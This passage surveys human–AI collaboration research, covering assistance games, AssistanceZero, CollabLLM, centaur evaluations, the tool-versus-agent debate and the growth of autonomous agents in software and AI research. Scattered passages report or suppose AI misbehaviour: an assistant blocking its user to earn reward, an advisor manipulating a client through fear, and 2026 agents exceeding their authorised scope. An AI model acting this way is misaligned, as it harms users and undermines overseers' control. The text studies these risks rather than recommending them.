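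*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines a game between a person and a machine. At each step, both observe the state of the world, s, and choose their actions, a_H for the person and a_R for the machine. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, while the machine has only a probability for each possible value. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

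The robot always aims to maximise the person's reward, and only its beliefs about the reward parameter θ change. If it watches someone reach for coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person without coming to want coffee itself.

Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, which can be any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she considered only her own output, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot with no other information would conclude that θ was between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her output is worth only 1, but the robot can infer that she values the two about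 equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her own output is worth 0.04 less, but the robot's is worth 3.2 more.

Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let the person decide. Suppose an assistant estimates a 60 per cent chance that its user wants an email sent. Sending it would be worth 10 if she does and −10 if she doesn't, so sending it immediately is worth 2 on average. Showing her the draft first is worth 6, because she will send it only if she wants to. If the chance is 99 per cent, sending immediately is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so the assistant should ask only if interrupting her reduces that value by less than 0.1.

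This assumes that she never makes a mistake. If she stops a share c of the unwanted emails and a share f of the wanted ones, asking is better only while the assistant's chance of being right is below c/(c + f). The same threshold applies to a reviewer who corrects a machine's answers. So an assistance game supports human direction as long as the machine is unsure and the person's decisions improve on its guesses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that a robot may also lose confidence after watching what a person does, and then choose not to act.

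The basic game has only one person, but a law practice has an owner, junior staff and clients, who may want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that serve several people at once. It points out that impossibility theorems about voting apply here too, so people may misrepresent what they want in order to steer the machine. One partial remedy is to have people show their preferences through choices that require them to give something up, so they lose more by misleading the machine.

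### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only small assistance games, usually with ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger one, in which a person and an assistant build a house together in the game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

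A standard training method mostly produced assistants that built little or nothing. Early in training, nearly every block they placed was wrong, so they learned to stop placing them. AssistanceZero avoids this problem by separating prediction from action. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next. The assistant then uses these predictions to search through possible moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

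Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated person based on recordings of five real players. They compared this assistant with two others trained in more familiar ways. One predicted the player's next action, like the autocomplete in a code editor, and the other also learned to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | Person's building actions | House completed | Share built by the assistant |
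|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

Real players also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

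The shared reward is important. In one experiment with the standard method, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped a little, but they warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### What the reward leaves out

AssistanceZero succeeded by reducing how much people had to build. That is what most people want from a builder, but people play Minecraft because they like building. The reward depended only on whether the blocks were right, not on who placed them.

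The simulated player still did most of the work because the assistant had to guess the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained programs that could see the blueprint, as candidates for the simulated player. In five minutes, these programs built about 96 per cent of the house on their own, while human players built 42 per cent. In the office-supplies game, the robot also works alone after the person's demonstration.

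Suppose a machine working alone produces a result worth 10. A person with the machine's help produces a result worth 8, but values taking part at 3. If the reward counts only the result, the machine should work alone, but if it also counts taking part, they should work together, because the total is then 8 + 3 = 11.

The definition of an assistance game allows for this, because the reward R depends on the person's action as well as on the state of the world. A designer can include the 3 for taking part, but it isn't included automatically, and it keeps the person involved only while the machine's lead is less than 3. A better machine that can produce 12 alone should work alone even when the reward includes the 3. The aim therefore won't survive every increase in capability unless people come to value taking part more as the machines improve.

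The 3 also has to belong to someone whose preferences count. When Zuckerberg's daughter bakes with her father, the people who enjoy the baking also instruct the agent. But a firm that buys an assistant sets the assistant's goal, and a lawyer's enjoyment of drafting a lease matters to the firm only if she will accept lower pay for it.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an AI assistant to learn to cooperate over many rounds. With these methods, the pair approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best joint strategy would have earned. Halving the average shortfall from that level takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the pair agrees on a simple code beforehand. Faster learning means that people repeat instructions less, but it also shortens the period in which the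 assistant needs a person to show it what to do.

### Leaving the choices to the person

Another approach is to reward a person's influence over what happens, without trying to guess their goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) call this influence *empowerment*. They measure it by the mutual information between a person's next action and the future, which is roughly how much an observer could learn about what will follow by seeing the action. Writing a line of code that everyone can predict gives a programmer no influence, while choosing between two equally likely lines that lead to different programs carries one bit of information. A good assistant would therefore write the predictable line and leave the choice to the programmer.

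Calculating this exactly is hard, so Ellis and colleagues use a language model to estimate how predictable the text is. They take a finished program, pick a point in it, and find the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. They then train the assistant to suggest only that continuation. Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent, and the model assigns probabilities of 98, 95, 93 and 40 per cent to the next four pieces of text. The first three have a combined probability of about 87 per cent, and adding the fourth would lower it to about 35 per cent, so the suggestion ends after the third. The method needs no human ratings, and the programs used for training were another model's attempts at 4,138 programming problems.

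The researchers first tested the assistant on 554 problems, with a language model acting as the programmer. With one small assistant model, the method more than doubled the success rate of the best alternative. They then asked 18 people to program with the trained assistant and with an untrained version of the same model, which made suggestions of up to 20 *tokens*, or pieces of words. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy the trained assistant more. The participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained version's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

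The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333 from the other assistant, and they were about half as long. People therefore accepted roughly 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other's. They preferred the assistant that seems to have done less of the work, which is encouraging for human participation. But the study was small and used competition-style problems, and the figures showing that more problems were solved come from the simulated programmer.

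A method that leaves people whatever a machine can't predict will leave them less to do as prediction improves. A stronger model could predict more of the program and would stop later. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that automatically carry out a person's predictable actions.

A person can also have a lot of influence while doing little work. Someone who tells a capable agent to build one kind of company rather than another has a very large effect on the future with a single sentence. An objective that directly rewards this influence would protect human direction of AI, specifically direction by whichever person the designer had chosen to empower.

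### Training for the whole conversation

Most chatbots learn from people's ratings of single answers, which makes them less likely to ask questions. A reply that asks which of two things the user meant looks less useful than a confident guess, even if the guess leads to ten minutes of corrections. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by scoring each answer by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go.

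For each possible answer, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The whole conversation is scored on the quality of the final result and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. The answer's reward is the average score over several simulated continuations. In one case, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The original model converted the text to lower case and removed common words without asking, and the final program failed. The retrained model asked about the details first and produced a program that passed every test.

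Wu and colleagues compared their training with simply instructing the original model to ask questions. In simulations, their best version for each task improved on the instructed model by:

- 3 percentage points on coding problems, from 11 to 14 per cent
- 4 points on mathematics, from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent.

They report an average improvement of 18.5 per cent across three tasks, the third being document writing, but this sounds larger than it is because the starting scores were low. A study in which 201 people wrote documents with one of the assistants is better evidence. Those who used the retrained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time than those who used the original. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", which is close to what Engelbart meant by augmentation. Others complained that it asked for information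 they had already given.

Like the 3 in the earlier example, the engagement rating rewards involving the user whatever the result. Because it measures how interactive the conversation is, a model could score well by asking pleasant questions that contribute nothing. Wu and colleagues limit this with the length penalty, but it also rewards the model for needing less from the user.

Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, blames the interface for much of the problem. Its *Interaction Models* argues that people are pushed out of the work "because the interface has no room for them", even when the work still needs them. Current models take turns with the user. They receive nothing while the user is typing, and they cannot take in anything new while they are answering. The company compares this to settling an important disagreement by email.

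The alternative is a model that processes sound, video and text in 200-millisecond slices, so it can listen while it speaks and interrupt when it detects a mistake. A second model works in the background on anything that takes longer. In a test of turn-taking, the first model responded in 0.4 seconds, against 0.57 for the fastest rival in the comparison. It scored 77.8 on a test of handling interruptions and background speech, against 54.3 for the best rival. These tests use recordings, so they measure whether the model responds well at the right moment, not whether a person and the model accomplish more together.

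A better interface will help people contribute what they know. For example, a lawyer could interrupt as soon as a draft misstates what her client wants, instead of discovering the mistake on page 30. But the interface can't give her anything to contribute if the machine already has an accurate account of the client's wishes and drafts better than she does. *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company released Inkling, its first widely available model, in July 2026.

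### Tests that leave the person out

Researchers tend to improve what they measure, and most tests measure a model working alone. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's finished work with a human expert's. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. These are sensible tests for an employer deciding whether to give a job to AI. But to score higher on them, developers have to build models that need less help.

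Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that testing AI systems on their own pushes the whole field towards replacing people. Such tests give little credit for asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping the user learn. Kulveit and colleagues also cite research by Bansal and others, which found that maximising a model's own accuracy can make a team of human and AI perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when a complicated model will fail.

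A made-up example shows how this could happen. Model A is right 90 per cent of the time, but its mistakes look like its correct answers. Reviewers correct 20 per cent of the mistakes and spoil 10 per cent of the correct answers, so review reduces accuracy to 83 per cent. Model B is right 86 per cent of the time and clearly marks its uncertain answers. Reviewers correct 70 per cent of its mistakes and spoil 2 per cent of its correct answers, which raises accuracy to 94 per cent. Testing the models without reviewers would rank A first, even though B with a reviewer is the most accurate arrangement.

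Kulveit and colleagues propose keeping solo tests, which are cheap and quick, and adding tests with simulated users, then tests with real people for systems nearly ready for release. As a starting point, they suggest giving real software problems to four groups: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI at the same time, and people and AI taking turns. Researchers would measure the quality of the code, the time taken and whether people accepted the right suggestions. They would also test people without AI before and after, to see whether they had learned anything.

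Such tests are slow and expensive, and their results vary with who takes part, because some people are better at using AI than others. Simulated users are cheaper, but Kulveit and colleagues concede that they are probably less biased, tired and varied than real people. CollabLLM's training has the same weakness. Developers already run some tests of what people can do with AI, for example when they check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

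### Scoring the pair

The most developed proposal for joint tests is the *centaur evaluation*, in which people and AI solve tasks together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, want researchers to use more of these tests. Each test specifies who the people are, what they and the model can see and do, and how to score the result.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* expresses the score of a person and a model working together as Y = f(K, L), where K is the amount of computing the model may use and L is the minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the person's score alone, and setting L to zero gives the model's. The derivative ∂f/∂L is how much an extra minute of human time adds to the score. Economists call this the marginal product of labour, and it is closely related to what an employer would pay for that time.

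Which of these numbers a leaderboard uses matters a lot. Suppose a person alone scores 50 on a task, and three models give the following results.

| Model | Model alone | Person and model | What the model adds to the person | What the person adds to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 85 | 35 | 15 |
| Q | 95 | 95 | 45 | 0 |
| R | 40 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

Q has the highest joint score, even though the person contributes nothing. It also gives the person the largest improvement, because anyone can copy its answers. A centaur evaluation that ranked models by either measure would still favour models that replace people, once a model was good enough. Ranking models by what the person adds would avoid this, but it would put R first. A developer could then imitate R by making a good model worse at working alone.

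Centaur evaluations are therefore more useful as a measurement than as a target. An employer could use them to learn that P needs a skilled user and Q doesn't, and a developer could use them to find where P's users waste their time, but they can't make P the better purchase. The Stanford group was still preparing its own evaluations in November 2026. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark based on real jobs from the labour market, also discusses the approach. It cites earlier research which found that letting people give a system feedback may reduce their trust in it, even when its accuracy improves.

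### Whether general progress helps both uses

Training and testing AI specifically to work with people would matter much less if general progress improved AI equally as a partner and as a replacement. A model that understands instructions better and makes fewer mistakes should be better at both. There is some evidence that general progress helps people who work with AI, even when the models were not designed specifically for that. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes experiments that randomly assigned professionals to models trained with different amounts of computing. It attributes about 56 per cent of the reduction in working time to greater computing power, and the other 44 per cent to everything else, including better algorithms and people's growing experience with AI.

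Other evidence suggests that some collaborative skills don't come automatically. On a set of ambiguous questions, Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o asked for clarification 15 per cent of the time and the much smaller Llama model 16 per cent. Collaboration training raised the Llama model's rate to 53 per cent, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90 to 72 per cent. These are old models, and newer ones may ask more often. But Thinking Machines Lab quotes a more recent document in which another developer acknowledged that the benefits of its model were "less clear" when people worked with it interactively than when it worked alone for long periods.

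Skills learned by assisting people can also carry over to autonomous work. An assistant that learns to infer a user's goal from a few actions is a better partner now and will need fewer instructions when it works alone. AssistanceZero's ability to learn from a single correction would be just as useful to an autonomous builder.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare collaboration training with general progress directly, for example by randomly assigning workers to a model trained to collaborate, an otherwise identical model without that training, or a newer general model. If people did best with the newer model, and the advantage of collaboration training disappeared in each new generation, the objection would be right. *CentaurBench* (2026) makes one of the necessary comparisons by testing language models on augmenting and automating real work tasks.

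The same experiment should vary how long people spend on each task, because a person and an AI can get better results together every year while the person contributes less. A lawyer drafting a contract with an AI is doing part of the work if an extra half-hour of her time still improves the contract, but she is only giving instructions if the improvement stops after the first minute, when she explains what the client wants.

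## Why assistants become autonomous agents

A lawyer uses a machine as an agent when she explains what her client wants and lets it draft the contract. This makes sense if another half-hour of her time would not improve the contract. But people also hand over work that they could still improve, because waiting for a person slows the machine down. Researchers argued about whether this would happen long before any agent could draft a contract.

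### A route planner for every problem

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) made the best-known early case for building tools instead of agents. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The institute, now called MIRI, wanted to ensure that the first machine vastly more intelligent than people would have goals compatible with human goals. Karnofsky thought any machine set loose to pursue a goal would be extremely dangerous, however carefully people had chosen the goal, and that a machine could be useful without one.

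Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. In the first step, both use the available data to work out which action would do best on some measure. A tool then explains the result to the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Programmers who can separate the two steps can choose to build the tool, and Karnofsky believed they could do this with nearly all existing software. He expected a tool with general intelligence to be "extraordinarily useful" and far safer than an agent. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal has since revived this idea.

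One objection was that a tool would need to collect data, which is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend what else to collect. Over time, he added, people could let it collect more by itself, skipping particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. This is sensible engineering, but it can also gradually turn a tool into an agent as people approve each reduction in review.

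Another objection was that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky regarded this as shortsighted greed, and thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. But there is also a more ordinary motive for building agents, since a customer who asks for the best flight to Rome often wants someone to book it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He accepted that a tool might turn out to be the right design, but not that it was obviously safe. Explaining a plan can be as hard as making it. If Deep Blue recommended moving a pawn, its full reason would be a tree of billions of possible moves. A medical system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted, so the person approving such a plan would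 have no good way of knowing when to refuse it.

Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally develops as tools. People mostly notice the programs they interact with, which are a small part of all software. Computers reallocate memory without a user's permission, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs execute orders in microseconds. In most cases, he argued, human advice takes too much effort to get or adds too little. When programs do rely on people, it is mostly for tasks the machine can't yet do alone, as in theorem-proving systems where a human suggests the route to a proof. His examples are mostly small decisions that nobody wants to make, so they don't show that people will give up the important ones. But they do show that the outcome depends on how much effort human advice takes and how much it adds, both of which change as machines improve.

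### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed achieving general capability without building a single general agent. He imagined a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. Together they could do almost anything, because one of the tasks would be developing new services. A superintelligent translator could draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry and still only translate text. To design an aircraft, one service would discuss the requirements with the customer, another would turn them into technical specifications, and others would generate and test designs. Some services might be agents, but the system's progress would not depend on an agent that rebuilt itself.

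Drexler also offered a partial answer to the worry that a tool might manipulate its user: developers can score its advice on what would happen if the user followed it, rather than on what actually happens. Suppose a client has a 50 per cent chance of following a plan that would be worth 10 to her, and is certain to follow another worth 6. A system scored on what actually happens does better by recommending the second plan, because recommending the first is worth only 5 on average. It would do better still by frightening her into following the first. A system scored on what would happen if she took its advice should recommend the first plan, and it gains nothing by pressuring her. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

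Drexler distinguished three ways people can be involved in developing AI. *Participation* means acting inside the process, which may delay it. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results, and *monitoring* means watching for danger in order to intervene. Guidance and monitoring need not delay the work, and he considered participation optional but possibly useful. Guidance and monitoring make up most of what human direction means, so direction could survive in his scheme without participation. He also expected services to automate human tasks bit by bit, potentially all of them. A translation service that never exceeds its task is safe in his sense, but it still competes with human translators.

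Drexler expected people to keep control of large decisions even under competition. A system that intercepts missiles has to react faster than a human can, but governments spend years on their nuclear strategies. A machine that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. This argument is good when decisions are rare and slow, but weaker when someone approves 50 small ones a day.

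### Nine minutes of approval

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI agents would outcompete AI tools for two independent reasons. Agents would work better because they don't have to wait for a person, and they would learn better because they could choose their own data and decide how to use their computing power.

The first reason is that human approval limits how much time a faster machine can save. Suppose a task takes one minute of machine time and nine minutes of a person's time to approve. Making the machine ten times faster shortens the whole task from ten minutes to 9.1, a saving of 9 per cent. Removing the approval step as well cuts it to six seconds. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the general rule that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole.

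A firm can also choose something in between, by approving one plan for ten tasks. The table shows how long the faster machine takes to complete all ten if approving the plan takes as long as approving one task.

| Approval | Time for ten tasks |
|---|---|
| A person approves every task | 91 minutes |
| A person approves one plan for all ten | 10 minutes |
| Nobody approves anything | 1 minute |

A firm could save 90 minutes by dropping approval completely, or 81 by approving only the plan. Speed is therefore a strong reason to stop approving each step, but a much weaker reason to stop setting the goal. However, a person who approves only the plan won't see a mistake in the seventh task.

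Cost is another reason to stop requiring human approval. Suppose each approval takes nine minutes of a reviewer's time at $1 a minute, the machine makes a mistake in 5 per cent of tasks, and the reviewer catches 40 per cent of those mistakes without introducing new ones. Each approval then costs $9 and prevents 0.02 mistakes on average, so it is worth the money only if a typical mistake costs more than $450. If the machine's error rate falls to 0.5 per cent, that threshold rises to $4,500. By this reasoning, people will keep approving large bank transfers for much longer than restaurant bookings.

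Programming assistants have already become much more autonomous. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how the company's engineers began by copying short pieces of code from a chatbot into their editors. From 2025, agents wrote and edited whole files, and they now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The amount of code each engineer merged into the company's codebase was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and in May Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged.

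Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. The models also became more capable over the same period, so the figures can't show how much of the rise came from letting them act. Still, the timing and what followed are both what Branwen's first claim would predict. As agents produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. Engineers still review code, but Claude now handles part of the approval by checking every proposed change before it goes into the codebase. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

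One person can oversee a lot of work this way. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. One engineer also supervised Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Agents are also spreading outside the companies that make them. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the share of projects that show agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic.

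The supervisor's understanding may not keep up with the AI's work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". That person still directs the work, in that they choose its goal and can stop it, but they would have trouble explaining to a colleague what the AI was doing.

### Choosing what to learn from

Branwen's second claim would matter even if people approved everything instantly. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest of 1,024 doses at which a drug works, and each test gives a clear answer. A system that chooses its own tests can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs ten tests. A system that receives the results in random order needs nearly 700 results on average, because it has to see both the lowest dose that works and the one just below it.

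A tool could get the same benefit by recommending each test to a person, as Karnofsky suggested. With ten drug trials, the wait for approval would hardly matter. But a system in training may make millions of small choices about which example to study or how long to work on a problem. That is too many for people to approve, so the learning advantage also depends on the system acting without permission.

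An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 offers suggestive evidence. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another, closed 97 per cent.

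However, the agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers, and used about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment also compared agents with people, whereas a direct test of Branwen's claim would compare an agent that picks its own experiments with the same model when a person picks them.

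Another of Anthropic's tests is closer to the dose example. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster by repeatedly rewriting and timing it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that these multiples depend on how much the starting code can be improved. The measured speed of each attempt determines what Claude tries next, and getting a person's approval for every run would take up most of the day.

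### How long an agent can work alone

Neither of Branwen's advantages matters much if an agent goes wrong soon after people stop watching. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, two years later. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

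A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, and the model may finish it much sooner. The figures come from software tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well an agent would negotiate a lease. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks.

Most importantly, few employers would accept a 50 per cent chance of success. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80 per cent reliability. The 80 per cent horizon grows at a similar rate, but is much shorter at any given time. A simple model, in which a fatal mistake is equally likely in every hour of a task, shows how much shorter it could be. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of t hours is 0.5^(t/h). The table applies this formula to a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, and shows how long the horizon at each level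 of reliability would take to reach 12 hours if it doubled every four months.

| Required success rate | Longest task now | Time until it reaches 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | – |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 6.5 months |
| 95% | 53 minutes | 15 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 24 months |

An employer who insists on a 99 per cent success rate can hand over only very short tasks today. But if the trend holds, the stricter standard delays automation by two years rather than preventing it. The delay would be longer if the trend slowed. Real systems also won't follow the formula exactly, and some may keep failing at one kind of task however short it is.

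Anthropic found in its January 2026 Economic Index report that in everyday use, too, Claude succeeded less often at tasks that would take a human longer.

### Where near-perfect is necessary

This decline supports the main economic argument for expecting collaboration to last. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, whereas a collaboration tool can be useful even if it often falls short. Nobody would tolerate a spreadsheet that made up values or a robotic surgeon that froze during a bypass operation. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite an AI-run vending machine whose customers persuaded it to give away PlayStations and stock live fish. A stethoscope misses many things but still helps because a doctor interprets what it picks up. Modern AI learns from examples instead of following fixed rules, which in their view makes it less trustworthy than ordinary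 software when it acts alone but more valuable as an adviser.

They are right about surgery, and their argument explains why agents have spread faster in programming than in medicine. But how reliable an agent has to be depends on whether someone can easily check its work and undo its mistakes. Suppose an agent succeeds at half its attempts, the attempts are independent, and an automatic test always recognises a success. The agent will succeed within five attempts 97 per cent of the time, and within seven attempts 99 per cent of the time. Programmers often have such tests, or something close to them. In other work, some mistakes can't be undone. The vending machine's owner could not recover the PlayStations, and a lawyer can't unsend a letter that concedes her client's case.

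Agents also pose a greater danger than occasional poor work. On several occasions in 2026, they exceeded the scope their developers had authorised, and developers paused some work in response. Unlike a stethoscope, whose errors are confined to the examination room, an agent with access to other computers can make mistakes on those computers too.

The reliability argument supports collaboration where errors are serious, hard to detect or irreversible. It is unclear how long this will last, because better agents need less help and better automatic checks let even mediocre agents work alone. Even Acemoglu and colleagues say only that the core work of teachers, health workers and craft workers is ill-suited to full automation "at least at present".

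### When the work is AI research

Keeping AI in a helping role is hardest in AI research, because much of the work is writing code and running experiments, which machines can check quickly. A company that speeds up this research also gets better machines sooner, and those machines can speed it up again, so delays from waiting for people compound.

When OpenAI announced its "research intern" in September 2026, it also published figures on how its researchers were using agents. Until June, people worked more hours in total than the agents did. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on them, at OpenAI's customer prices. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

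But the agents still needed help. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what they wrote. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. This figure doesn't measure how much people contributed, because a one-line correction counts the same as extensive help. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

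Anthropic published its own index the same month, reporting that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. "Leads" here means that Claude does the leading work under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

The two companies' figures are hard to compare. OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person stepped in. In its June document, Anthropic counts a programming session as successful only if another copy of Claude judges that Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. By that stricter definition, Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

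Both companies are measuring themselves, with their own models as judges, and both have reasons to want impressive results. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. In a later poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, which the company suspects was somewhat too high. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. If that happens, a low share of fully automated work would be little reassurance.

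Choosing what to investigate is the part of research that most clearly still belongs to people, and Anthropic has tried to test how well models do it. Its researchers found 129 moments in real sessions where a person had taken an unproductive detour. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the human's choice. It preferred the suggestion of the best model in November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and that of the best model in April 2026 64 per cent of the time.

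This test deliberately used moments when the person had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If every decision resembled one of these two sets, the April model would beat people overall only if people chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. Researchers therefore still seem to have better judgement than the models, but a model that could detect when a researcher was heading for a dead end would already be useful to work with.

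It is less clear how much of that judgement OpenAI wants people to keep exercising. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher planned for March 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI says the system will work under human supervision. Both could be true if people move from the kind of participation Drexler describes to guidance and monitoring, where they choose the broad aims and check the results.

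Checking takes time, however. With 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, a researcher who did nothing but check the agents' work would have a little over two and a half hours for each agent workday. If the agents did ten times as much, she would have about 15 minutes.

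## How AI is used at work and what has happened to jobs

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have early access to the best agents, and their employers are keen to see these agents used. Evidence about other workers comes from chat records, payrolls, interviews and surveys. So far, it suggests there have been few layoffs, but also fewer openings for young people in the occupations most exposed to AI.

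### How Anthropic sorts conversations

Anthropic's Economic Index uses Claude to classify conversations with Claude by how the user works with it. The classification has five patterns, divided into two groups.

| Pattern | Group | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a task and takes the result, such as a translated document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over a task, then sends the result back for changes |
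| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works through the task together with Claude |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for an explanation |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on their own work |

Some similar conversations can be classified differently, one as automation and another as augmentation. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. That is a feedback loop, so it counts as automation. If the user had also rewritten a sentence herself, the exchange might have counted as task iteration, which is a form of augmentation. Changes of a few percentage points in the totals may therefore mean very little.

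The first report came out in February 2025, according to eWeek's *Understanding AI’s Impact on the Economy*. The accompanying paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), covered more than four million conversations on Claude.ai, the service for individual users. It found that about 36 per cent of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. Automation overtook augmentation for the first time in August 2025, but The Decoder reports that augmentation was ahead again by the next report, in January 2026.

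| Report | Augmentation, Claude.ai | Automation, Claude.ai | Directive use alone, Claude.ai | Business programming interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 57% | 43% | – | Not covered |
| September 2025 | Below automation | Above augmentation | 39% | Mostly automation |
| January 2026 | 52% | 45% | 32% | Mostly automation |
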